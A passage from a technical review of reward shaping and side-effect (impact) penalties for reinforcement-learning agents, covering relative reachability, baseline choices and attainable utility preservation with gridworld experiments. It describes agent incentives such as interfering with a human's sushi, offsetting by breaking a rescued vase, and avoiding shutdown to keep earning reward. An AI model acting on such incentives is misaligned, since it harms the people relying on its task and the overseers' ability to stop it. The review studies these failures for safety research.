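for every action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Ψ is then the new optimal value. This is why a small impact penalty can leave behaviour unchanged without being potential-based, as it does at low weights in the two-route example. But to rely on this condition, a designer has to know which actions are optimal, and potential-based rewards are safe without that knowledge.

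### What happens when the episode ends

In a task that ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish. It depends on the state in which the agent finishes and, if γ is below 1, on when it finishes, so it can change the optimal policy.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states, g₁ and g₂. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to g₁ and earns nothing, while another leads to g₂ and earns 100, so the agent should choose g₂. If g₁ has a potential of 1,000 and g₂ a potential of 10, then with shaping, entering g₁ earns 1,000γ and entering g₂ earns 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers g₁ whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

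Setting Φ = 0 at the terminal state, while still adding the shaping reward on the final move, fixes this. The shaping reward on that move is then −Φ(s), which cancels whatever potential the agent has built up. In the example, the two actions again earn 0 and 100. Grześ shows that omitting the shaping reward on the final move, as he had earlier proposed, only moves the problem back a step, since the sum then ends with the potential of the state before the terminal one.

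Shaping affects endless and episodic tasks differently because, by convention, a terminal state gives no reward. If shaping continued there forever, each step would add γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ, for a discounted total of −Φ, which would exactly cancel the leftover term. When the episode ends, these amounts are not added, so the leftover term remains.

Müller and Kudenko point out that the potential must also be zero at the state where a time limit cuts an episode short. A nonzero potential there preserves invariance only if no action can affect the term it adds to the return, for example if every episode has the same length and every final state has the same potential.

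They also note that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. In an episodic task, this potential violates the boundary condition at the terminal state, so a constant penalty per step can change the optimal policy.

### Potentials that change, and arbitrary advice

A designer may want to revise the potential while the agent is learning. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the theory for this case, which starts from a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko. If Φₜ is the potential at time t, the added reward is

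Fₜ = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The sum still telescopes because the shaping reward uses the same version of the potential when the agent enters a state as when it leaves. The optimal policies therefore stay the same, as long as the potentials are bounded in an endless task or set to zero when an episode ends.

Many learning programs store past transitions and reuse them, which makes the pairing easy to break. If a program updates Φ(s′) in a stored transition but keeps the old Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel. If it recalculates both with the current potential, the reward is potential-based again, but the agent then learns from a sequence of different reward functions. Bahrpeyma treats how this affects learning as an open question.

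A potential can also depend on the action. The added reward is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), and it shifts the optimal Q-value by −Φ(s, a). This shift varies between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before choosing the action with the highest value.

In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues used such potentials in a method meant to let an agent take any advice without changing its optimal policies. An adviser supplies an arbitrary bounded reward e(s, a), and the agent learns a potential from it, step by step, as the value function for the reward −e. They argued that if this potential started at zero, the agent could ignore the shift it causes in the action values and choose the action with the highest shaped value.

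Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in that argument. The shift at any moment depends on the current potential, whatever its initial value was. The consequence is easiest to see once the potential has settled. It then satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −e(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′, a′)]

Rearranging this shows that the expected added reward, γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a), equals e(s, a). On average, the agent therefore receives the raw advice, which can change the optimal policy like any other reward.

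Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a 2-by-2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an adviser who gave 1 for moving away from it. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method didn't converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration didn't help. Adding the current potential back before each choice fixed the problem but slowed learning when the advice was good. Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the reward unchanged and biasing the agent towards the advised actions at first, then gradually reducing this bias to zero.

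More recent conversions start from bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states. One approach in Bahrpeyma's review subtracts every bonus back out before the episode ends, in a way that doesn't depend on the agent's future actions. A 2025 method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, drops the requirement that the bonuses cancel, so the total bonus can depend on what the agent does. It uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the bonus so that actions that are optimal for the task stay tied for best and the others stay worse. This guarantee assumes that training ends with stable policies. On the exploration-heavy video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the method kept the benefit of the bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than no bonus.

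None of these conversions would be useful for an impact penalty, because they would remove the change in optimal behaviour that the penalty is meant to produce.

### Distance from the starting state as a potential

It is possible to remove that change by accident. Suppose a designer wants to discourage movement away from the starting state and sets Φ(s) = −d(s; s₀). The added reward, with its weight, is

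−β { γ d(s′; s₀) − d(s; s₀) }

In an endless task with bounded d, this term doesn't change the optimal policies at any β, because its total is βd(s₀; s₀), which is zero for every policy. This is true even though the term looks like a sensible impact penalty, since it lowers the agent's reward when the agent moves away from s₀ and raises it when the agent returns.

An agent that breaks a vase and never mends it also incurs no net penalty. If the broken vase adds 0.2 to the distance, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the agent receives a penalty of 0.18 on the step when the vase breaks. On every later step it receives a reward of −(0.18 − 0.2) = 0.02. The discounted sum of these rewards is 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 as of the following step, or 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 as of the step when the vase breaks, which cancels the penalty.

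In an episodic task, the result depends on how the designer treats the terminal state. If the potential there is still −d, the added rewards sum to −βγᵀd(sₜ₌ᵀ; s₀), which is a penalty on the final state alone. In the two-route example, the short route ends with the door open and the vase broken, at a distance of 0.3, and the long route ends with only the door open, at 0.1. The values are

- short route: 0.9³ − 0.9⁴ × 0.3β ≈ 0.729 − 0.197β
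- long route: 0.9⁵ − 0.9⁶ × 0.1β ≈ 0.590 − 0.053β
- staying put: 0

The agent goes around the vase once β exceeds about 0.96 and gives up on the goal at about 11.1, compared with 0.77 and 5.90 under the stepwise penalty. If the designer instead follows the standard advice of setting the terminal potential to zero, the last move adds back the whole distance, and the agent breaks the vase however large β is. This penalty therefore affects the agent's behavior only through its end term, the same term that causes errors in ordinary shaping.

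### Why impact penalties escape the theorem

No later reward offsets the usual penalty with the starting state as baseline, −βd(s′; s₀). In an endless task, an agent that breaks a vase therefore receives a lower total from this term than one that leaves it alone, so by Jenner and colleagues' test the penalty can't be potential-based.

Stepwise inaction comes closer to the potential form. If nothing in the world moves by itself, a no-op leaves the state as it was, so the penalty compares s′ with s. Suppose the designer charged the plain difference d(s′; s₀) − d(s; s₀), with refunds for moving back. Only the factor γ is missing, but that is enough to break the cancellation. Over an endless task, these charges sum to

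(1 − γ) { d(s₁; s₀) + γ d(s₂; s₀) + γ² d(s₃; s₀) + … }

which is the ordinary starting-state penalty multiplied by 1 − γ.

The deviation measures used in practice also never offset an earlier penalty with a later reward, because they are never negative. Attainable utility preservation, for example, penalises the absolute value of changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Relative reachability replaces negative differences with zero, so it counts only the states that have become harder to reach.

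Suppose an agent opens a door, adding 0.1 to its distance from the start, and closes it on the next move, with γ = 0.9. A potential-based penalty would total zero. The plain difference gives a total penalty of 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. Taking absolute values gives 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, and truncating at zero gives 0.1, because closing the door no longer reduces the penalty. An agent that never touches the door ends in the same state with no penalty under any of these rules.

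The original bicycle reward was truncated too, since it rewarded progress and did not penalize retreat. Because the added term was a bonus, truncation let the agent gain reward by going in loops. When the added term is a penalty, truncation makes the agent lose reward on each loop, so it has no reason to repeat them. An absolute value inside the potential is harmless, because |x(s) − x(s₀)| is still a function of the state. The cancellation fails when the designer takes the absolute value of the change in potential between consecutive steps.

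When the world changes by itself, added rewards that use the stepwise baseline don't telescope, even without absolute values or truncation. On the conveyor belt, the vase breaks on step 5 unless the agent takes it off. In this example, a state scores 1 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken. The added reward at each step is the score of the actual next state minus the score of the state a no-op would have produced, without inaction rollouts. An agent that removes the vase on step 1 earns nothing, because the vase would have survived that step anyway. An agent that waits and removes it on step 5 earns 1, discounted by γ⁴. Both agents begin in the same state and can be in the same state after step 5, so a potential-based reward would have given them equal totals.

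In a deterministic world with the inaction baseline, −d(s; bₜ) is a valid time-dependent potential, and a shaping reward built from it would leave the optimal policies of an endless task unchanged. But designers use a penalty that subtracts d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁) from the reward when the agent enters a state and doesn't add it back when the agent leaves, so the total penalty depends on the agent's actions.

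## Relative reachability and the choice of baseline

A penalty can change behaviour for the worse, depending on how it measures deviation and on the baseline. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed measuring deviation by the states that the agent can no longer reach. The 2019 rewrite of the paper, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, traces some bad incentives to the deviation measure and others to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues favoured the inaction baseline in 2018 and stepwise inaction in 2019, then moved back towards inaction in 2020.

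### Reachability

Let N be the number of steps that a policy takes to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ]

Here γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability, which the designer can set separately from the agent's own γ. If y is ten steps away and γᵣ = 0.99, its reachability is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. If no policy ever gets there, its reachability is 0. This is the optimal value for an agent that receives a reward of 1 on reaching y and nothing otherwise, so it obeys a Bellman equation:

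R(y; y) = 1

R(x; y) = γᵣ maxₐ E[R(z; y)] for x ≠ y

The expectation is over the next state z. With γᵣ = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever reaching y, which is either 1 or 0 in a deterministic world. The recursion then has more than one solution, since setting every R to 1 also satisfies it. The correct solution is the smallest nonnegative one, which repeated substitution finds if R starts at 0 for every state other than y.

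The choice of γᵣ determines whether reversible changes are penalized. Suppose the agent could mend a broken vase in 20 steps. With undiscounted reachability (γᵣ = 1), breaking the vase incurs no penalty, because the state with the whole vase is still reachable. At γᵣ = 0.99, the reachability of that state falls from 1 to about 0.82. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna gave this as the reason for discounting when the agent can repair what it breaks.

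The simplest deviation measure built on reachability is unreachability, which is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state b:

d(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

Earlier work on safe exploration used a similar idea, often as a constraint that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state.

### Why unreachability fails in the Box environment

The Box environment is a small gridworld in which a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest route takes five moves and pushes the box down into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. A seven-move route pushes the box right, where the agent can push it back.

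Neither route lets the agent restore the starting state exactly. After pushing the box right and then back, the agent is standing on the other side of it. The starting state therefore has reachability 0 after a push in either direction, so unreachability is at its maximum of 1. The penalty gives the agent no reason to take the safer route, which is two moves longer, whatever the penalty's weight.

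Relative reachability compares the current state with the baseline by what the agent can reach from each. It is the average loss of reachability over all states x:

d(s; b) = average over x of max{ R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 }

Once the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. If the agent pushes the box to the right instead, it can still move the box afterward, so fewer states are out of reach. The penalty is therefore smaller, and the longer route can be optimal.

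An environment with two vases has four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. All four are reachable while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase makes two states unreachable, for a deviation of 0.5, and breaking the other makes a third unreachable, for a deviation of 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases, so under that measure an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking the other.

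Krakovna and colleagues object that unreachability penalises an agent equally for breaking one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking more vases, but each extra vase adds less than the one before. If the vases break independently, each breakage halves the number of states still reachable, so the deviation after k breakages is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. That is 0.5 for one vase, about 0.999 for ten and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. The tenth vase adds only about 0.001, so a weight that protects the first vase may not protect the tenth.

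The truncation at zero applies to each state separately, so new options can't make up for lost ones. They can under a penalty on lost empowerment, the measure of an agent's influence that Amodei and colleagues considered. If the agent replaced a dish of sushi with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, and the penalty would then be zero even though the sushi was destroyed. Relative reachability would still penalize the agent for every state containing the sushi that it could no longer reach.

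### What relative reachability leaves out

The average gives every state the same weight, although people care far more about some states than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback. On AXRP, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and neutral about values. In an example she cited from Stuart Armstrong, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but people may mind if it is special. A measure needs some information about human preferences to distinguish the two cases.

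Relative reachability also counts only the states that the agent itself can reach. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) applies this objection to a bystander who shares the environment with an AI assistant. A reachability measure would not change if the assistant left every state accessible but made the bystander's own actions matter less, for example because some states could then be reached only with another agent's help.

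The exact measure is also hard to compute because it requires the reachability of every state from every other, which means a million values for a world with 1,000 states. In large worlds, an agent may also never return to exactly the same state. The 2018 version therefore includes a variant that gives partial credit for reaching similar states. Being at distance δ from the target earns e^(−δ), which is 1 at the target and falls towards 0 further away. If the distance between any two different states is infinite, this variant reduces to ordinary reachability. However, the designer must supply the distance between states, which brings back some of the dependence on features that reachability was meant to avoid.

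### The starting state and the sushi belt

The starting-state baseline is the easiest to compute, and it works well if the agent is the only source of change. The Sushi environment has another source, a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. A human eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt on the way.

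Once the human has eaten the sushi, every state containing it is unreachable. The starting state contained it, so the agent receives a penalty for a change it did not cause. The agent can avoid this penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before the human eats it. Interfering in this way is optimal whenever the penalty the agent avoids is larger than the reward it loses by interfering.

A five-state version in the appendix of the 2018 paper makes the comparison exact. On the first move the agent either puts the sushi away, which costs m, or waits while the human eats it. On the second move it reaches the goal, after which it can go nowhere else. With undiscounted reachability, and counting lost states instead of averaging, the charges against the starting state are

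- sushi eaten: 3 states lost after the first move and 4 after the second, for a total of 7β
- sushi put away: 0 states lost after the first move and 4 after the second, for a total of 4β

The agent therefore takes the sushi away whenever 3β > m. In the second case, nothing is lost after the first move because the agent could still put the sushi back.

With the inaction baseline, the human has eaten the sushi in the comparison state after the first move. Leaving the sushi alone then gives a total loss of β, and putting it away gives a total loss of 2β plus m. The agent leaves it alone at every weight, because the sushi is now eaten in both the actual state and the comparison state.

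### Inaction and the rescued vase

Inaction can mean at least two things. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on, while Krakovna and colleagues compare it with one in which the agent is present but takes only no-ops. Lindner and colleagues note that these baselines can differ, since an agent may affect its environment just by being there.

The inaction baseline creates a problem when the task is to prevent something. In the Vase environment, for example, the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off the conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an agent that has saved it is penalized for the difference at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

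This offsetting depends on how long the agent has left. Suppose that it can break the saved vase in one move at a cost of m, and that T steps remain. The broken-vase state is one step away, so its reachability is γᵣ where the baseline's is 1, and the charge is β(1 − γᵣ) per step. Ignoring the agent's own discounting, it breaks the vase if

m < Tβ(1 − γᵣ)

With γᵣ = 0.99, β = 10 and 15 steps left, the right-hand side is 1.5, so a reward of −1 per move doesn't stop the agent from breaking the vase. With γᵣ = 1, the right-hand side is zero and the agent leaves the vase intact.

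The 2018 version attributed offsetting mainly to the deviation measure. A symmetric distance between states penalizes the agent as much for preventing an irreversible event as for causing it, so Krakovna and colleagues proposed an asymmetric measure. Undiscounted relative reachability removes the incentive to offset in the Vase environment, because an intact vase can still be broken and no option has been lost.

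Undiscounted relative reachability ignores all reversible changes. In the 2018 Sushi experiment, agents using it with the inaction baseline sometimes pushed the sushi off the belt by accident, and then had no incentive to put it back because the baseline state, with the sushi eaten, was still reachable. The paper suggests discounting as a fix, but with the inaction baseline, discounting also produces offsetting in the Vase environment.

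### Stepwise inaction

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, changed the baseline instead. Their example is a robot rewarded for rescuing items thrown away by mistake. With the inaction baseline, it might rescue a vase, collect the reward and then dispose of the vase anyway. They introduced stepwise inaction, under which the robot is penalized for the rescue only once, when it receives the reward. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so throwing it away would be a new deviation.

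Stepwise inaction also avoids interference in the Sushi environment. If the human eats the sushi during a step, the sushi is gone in both the actual next state and the state after a no-op, so the agent incurs no penalty. Turner and colleagues describe each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that the world already suits people when the agent arrives. For the inaction baseline, it is that processes already under way will make the world suit them. For stepwise inaction, it is that people and other processes keep adjusting the world in response to what the agent does.

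In its plain form, this baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is still whole and the agent could still take it off the belt. When the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its most recent action, so the actual state matches the baseline and the agent receives almost no penalty for destroying the vase.

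### Inaction rollouts

Inaction rollouts correct this by simulating no-op actions from both the actual next state and the baseline state, then comparing the resulting futures. In the example, the vase breaks in the rollout from the actual state but not in the one from the baseline, so the agent receives the penalty for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

*Conservative Agency* compares the two futures at a single later time step. This is simple to compute, but it doesn't account for effects that appear after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over the whole future. Let V(s) be any value that the deviation measure compares, such as the reachability of one particular state, and let I(s) be the state that follows s after a no-op in a deterministic world. The rollout value is

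RV(s) = (1 − γ) { V(s) + γ V(I(s)) + γ² V(I(I(s))) + … }

The factor 1 − γ turns the discounted sum into a weighted average, since the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). Separating the first term gives

RV(s) = (1 − γ) V(s) + γ · (1 − γ) { V(I(s)) + γ V(I(I(s))) + … }

Everything after the first γ is the rollout value of I(s), so

RV(s) = (1 − γ) V(s) + γ RV(I(s))

The recursion printed in the 2019 paper, (1 − γ){V(s) + γ RV(I(s))}, wrongly multiplies the second term by an extra factor of 1 − γ. If nothing in the world moves, then I(s) = s, and the average of V over the future should be V itself. The derived recursion gives this result, but at γ = 0.99 the printed one gives about 0.01 V.

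The paper's recursion for unreachability needs a similar correction. Its definition is 1 minus the weighted average of R over the pairs of states in the two rollouts. Writing D for this measure, the same separation of the first term gives

D(s; b) = (1 − γ) { 1 − R(s; b) } + γ D(I(s); I(b))

The printed version has R(s; b) in place of 1 − R(s; b), as well as the extra factor.

For relative reachability, the designer computes the rollout value of each state's reachability from both the actual state and the baseline, then averages the losses as before. In the belt example, let V be the undiscounted reachability of a state with a whole vase. The rollout from the actual state gives 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, with a discounted average of 1 − γ². The rollout from the baseline gives 1 throughout, so the difference is γ², or 0.81 at γ = 0.9. Damage that appears k steps later contributes γᵏ to the difference,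 so a vase that breaks after 50 steps adds only about 0.005 at γ = 0.9.

Lindner and colleagues object that the simulated agent can't follow up on what it started. An agent that jumps would normally plan its landing, but in the rollout it does nothing after leaving the ground. The penalty therefore includes damage the agent would have prevented. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. The penalty for an action would then depend on the policy the agent is still learning. The reward function would no longer be fixed, which is a condition of the earlier results on optimal policies.

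### The 2019 experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and deviation measure with tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated Q-value for each state-action pair in a table and updates the table after each step. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. The share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000 episodes and then stayed at zero. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

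The agents estimated reachability from the transitions they had seen, starting from the assumption that no state can be reached from any other. This method also assumed a deterministic environment. Discounted versions used γᵣ = 0.99.

Each environment had a performance score, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designer really wanted. The researchers rescaled it so that 1 stood for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired behaviour. For every penalty in every environment, they tried penalty weights β of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300, and kept the one with the highest average performance over the last 100 episodes. A low score therefore means that none of these weights worked well, but a high score is weaker evidence for a penalty, because a designer without the hidden score couldn't choose the weight this way.

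The table shows how agents with unreachability and relative reachability penalties behaved. "Losses only" is the truncated form of relative reachability given above, and "all changes" uses absolute differences, so it also penalises gains in reachability.

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Leaves sushi | Saves vase | Box in corner |
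| Starting state | Relative reachability | Takes sushi | Saves vase | Box to the right |
| Inaction | Unreachability, discounted | Leaves sushi | Puts vase back | Box in corner |
| Inaction | Unreachability, undiscounted | Leaves sushi | Saves vase | Box in corner |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, discounted | Leaves sushi | Puts vase back | Box to the right |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Leaves sushi | Saves vase | Box to the right |
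| Inaction | Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | Leaves sushi | Puts vase back | Box to the right |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Leaves sushi | Saves vase | Box in corner |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Leaves sushi | Saves vase | Box to the right |

In the Sushi environment, reaching the goal gave a reward of 50 and ended the episode, and moves gave no reward. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to prefer either route and usually left the sushi alone. Relative reachability scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, while all penalties scored close to 1 with the other two baselines.

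Unreachability with the starting-state baseline didn't cause interference, but only because the agent in this gridworld can't restore the starting state even if it saves the sushi. The penalty is therefore at its maximum whatever the agent does. Krakovna acknowledged on AXRP that the environment doesn't quite demonstrate the interference incentive for this measure.

In the Vase environment, taking the vase off the belt earned a reward of 50, episodes lasted 20 steps, and moving again left the reward unchanged. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so any lower score came from the penalty. With the inaction baseline, agents using either discounted unreachability or discounted relative reachability scored 0. Agents using the undiscounted measures avoided offsetting if the measures penalised only losses, because saving the vase then incurred no penalty that the agent could later remove. With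 the stepwise inaction baseline, agents did well under every penalty.

In the Box environment, the agent with no penalty and every agent with an unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner and scored 0. Agents with a relative reachability penalty scored close to 1 with all three baselines. The attainable utility measure, which compares how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, gave the same results as relative reachability in the Sushi and Box environments. In the Vase environment, the losses-only version of attainable utility with the inaction baseline sometimes avoided offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to convergence problems.

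The 2018 experiments, with five runs per setting, compared relative reachability with a simpler penalty on the positions of the agent and the object. In the Vase environment with the inaction baseline, agents with the position penalty saved the vase but then put it back at low weights, and never touched it at higher weights. The vase broke in both cases, so no weight produced an agent that saved the vase and left it safe. In the Box environment, the position penalty was the same for pushing the box down or to the right. Relative reachability gave the best score at weights from 0.05 to 2. The 2018 version of relative reachability summed over states instead of averaging, so its weights aren't comparable with those of 2019.

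These results match the incentives derived above, but environments this small can't establish much more than that. The results also depend on how the environments are designed. Krakovna said on AXRP that in her first version of the Vase environment, the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect more reward. She prevented this by arranging the belt so that an agent that had put the vase back could never catch up with it. By 2021 she was less enthusiastic about this test, because the problem came partly from a badly designed task reward.

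### When doing nothing is unsafe

All penalties based on inaction treat the results of inaction as acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where a no-op at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, the rollouts from the actual state and from the baseline both end in a crash, after which the coffee makes no difference. The agent therefore receives little or no penalty for the spill. The same is true of worse damage, as long as the crash would have caused it too.

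The inaction baseline is safer if the car was parked when the episode began. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving, in which case inaction from the start also ends in a crash. Naiff and Goel extend the objection to any task that becomes dangerous if the agent stops halfway. Krakovna noted on AXRP that outside toy environments, it may not be clear which action is the no-op.

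The usual reply is to replace the no-op with a policy known to be safe. For the car, this could be one that smoothly follows the road. Krakovna and colleagues accept that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task, and Lindner and colleagues add that building one from expert knowledge takes time and isn't always possible. They consider the problem unsolved for tasks that need continuous control.

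*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times a harm rate from the expected outcome, and measures harm relative to a reference action that the designer specifies in advance or takes from a baseline policy. One of its applications is medicine, where surgery on an early-stage patient can do more harm than a less invasive treatment. That treatment could serve as the reference, whereas leaving the patient untreated might be dangerous. The designer then has to know a reasonable default for each situation, which is part of the knowledge that impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

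Another possible default is to ask a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. Its reference point is the expected performance of an agent that always hands decisions over. This is a standard for judging performance, not a state from which to measure change, so an impact penalty would also need a prediction of what the human would do.

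Inaction can be a poor baseline in a chaotic world, even where it is safe. Lindner and colleagues objected to Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme because chaos pushes a penalised agent towards doing nothing, and this objection applies to stepwise inaction as much as to the inaction baseline. Lowering the penalty's weight lets real damage through along with the harmless differences. Lindner and colleagues think this matters less if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such large effects, since the agent can do most tasks without them. They suggest returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities, averaged over all outside disturbances, instead of comparing two particular futures.

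### Delayed effects against offsetting

In 2019 stepwise inaction with rollouts seemed the best of the three baselines. Krakovna and colleagues turned against it in their 2020 paper on future tasks because it removes the agent's reason to undo effects that nobody wants. Some later work still uses it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers the same three baselines and chooses stepwise inaction because it doesn't penalise inaction or penalise one action repeatedly.

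Suppose an agent has to start a conveyor belt to bring a parcel within reach, and a vase further along the belt will fall and break unless the agent stops the belt after collecting the parcel. Under stepwise inaction with rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it starts the belt, because the vase breaks in the simulated future where it starts the belt but not in the one where it does nothing. This penalty applies whether or not the agent later stops the belt. At the next step, the vase also breaks in the default future, so stopping the belt does not cancel the earlier penalty, and it incurs a second one if the measure penalises all changes. The agent therefore lets the vase fall if it has anything else to gain from its time.

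In the inaction baseline, the belt never starts and the vase stays whole. The agent is penalized at every step from the moment the vase breaks, so it has a reason to stop the belt in time. Stopping the belt is also offsetting, but here the designer wants it. The 2020 paper's example is an agent that leaves a front door open on its way to the shops.

Stepwise inaction treats the effects of every past action as part of the new default. This prevents the agent from destroying a vase it was asked to save, but it also gives the agent no incentive to clean up after itself. Rollouts penalize the agent for a delayed effect before it occurs, but they can't make it worthwhile to prevent the effect after that penalty.

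Krakovna's answer, explained on AXRP, is to use something closer to the inaction baseline and let the task reward prevent harmful offsetting. In the Vase environment, the agent earned a single reward for taking the vase off the belt and lost nothing by breaking it afterwards. If it instead earned ρ at every step on which the vase was safe, breaking the vase would lose ρ per step and avoid only the penalty, βd. The agent would keep the vase safe as long as ρ > βd. Ignoring what the agent loses by moving, this is roughly the condition for saving the vase to be worthwhile, so an agent willing to save it would also leave it safe.

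Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to preventing offsetting by continuing to reward the agent after it completes the task. First, the states that follow completion can have side effects of their own, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent accept those side effects. Second, many tasks have no distinct point of completion, and the agent earns reward throughout. Third, an agent that continues to earn reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being shut down.

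Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna, pointed out that an inaction baseline also counts a task's intended benefits as impact. People want a cure for cancer so that patients live longer and do things they otherwise couldn't, but these effects differ from a world in which the AI did nothing, and no task reward could list them all in advance. Krakovna agreed that they are hard to separate from side effects. She suggested resetting the baseline when the agent completes its task, so that the results become part of the default, but called this "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer.

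Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph of the environment to separate the two kinds of offsetting. The designer could identify everything that follows from reaching the goal and stop the agent from interfering with it, while leaving the agent free to undo its other effects. In the parcel example, the agent could stop the belt but couldn't send the parcel back. This requires such a graph and a clear goal state, and they leave tasks without a clear goal state as an open problem.

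Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a fixed number of steps and compares the outcome with that of doing nothing for the same period. During that period, the agent has a reason to undo its temporary effects. Afterward, its changes become part of the new baseline, though delayed effects that appear later are not penalized. They consider short-term offsetting mostly useful, or at worst not too harmful. Reversing a change made long ago is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

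## Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability measures an agent's options by the states it can still reach. In the 2019 paper that introduced stepwise inaction, Turner and colleagues instead measured options by how much reward the agent could earn if it switched to other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes the agent for any increase or decrease in its ability to achieve those goals.

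Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated game in which the designer supplies a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designer notices mistakes and supplies a corrected one. Suppose an error in the reward function sends a robotic factory assistant to the wrong place, and the robot breaks an expensive machine on the way. The designer can correct the destination in the next round, but the new reward function won't repair the machine. The agent therefore needs to remain able to do well under the correct reward function, even though nobody has specified it yet.

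Attainable utility preservation is designed to protect the agent's ability to pursue goals in general. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine with every goal that requires its products. Such damage may therefore make even goals chosen without any thought of paint or machines harder to achieve. If so, an agent that stays able to achieve those goals will probably also stay able to achieve the right goal.

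### The penalty and its scale

The designer chooses n extra reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ. The paper calls these auxiliary reward functions, but the agent never receives the rewards, so "auxiliary goals", Turner's phrase in a 2021 interview on AXRP, is less confusing. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the optimal Q-value for goal i, which is the most the agent could expect to earn if it took action a in state s and then pursued only goal i. The penalty adds up the changes in these values compared with a no-op:

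PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

This is a stepwise inaction penalty whose deviation measure is a difference in values. If the reward for goal i depends only on the state, both Q-values include the same immediate reward, which cancels:

Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) = γ { E[Vᵢ(s′)] − E[Vᵢ(b′)] }

Vᵢ is the optimal value for goal i, and b′ is the state that follows the no-op. The penalty compares expected values, so it is always zero for a no-op, even when transitions are random.

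Relative reachability is nearly a special case of AUP in which the agent has one auxiliary goal for each state, worth 1 on reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and the penalty counts only losses. Krakovna and colleagues add the condition that the agent can't reach the same state again later in the episode, because otherwise it could collect the reward repeatedly and the value would exceed the reachability. AUP can require much less computation. In a world with 1,000 states and five actions, 30 auxiliary goals require 150,000 Q-values, while relative reachability requires a million reachability values.

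The size of the penalty depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by the agent's total ability after a no-op, which has to be positive:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

The agent's full reward is then

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − β · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

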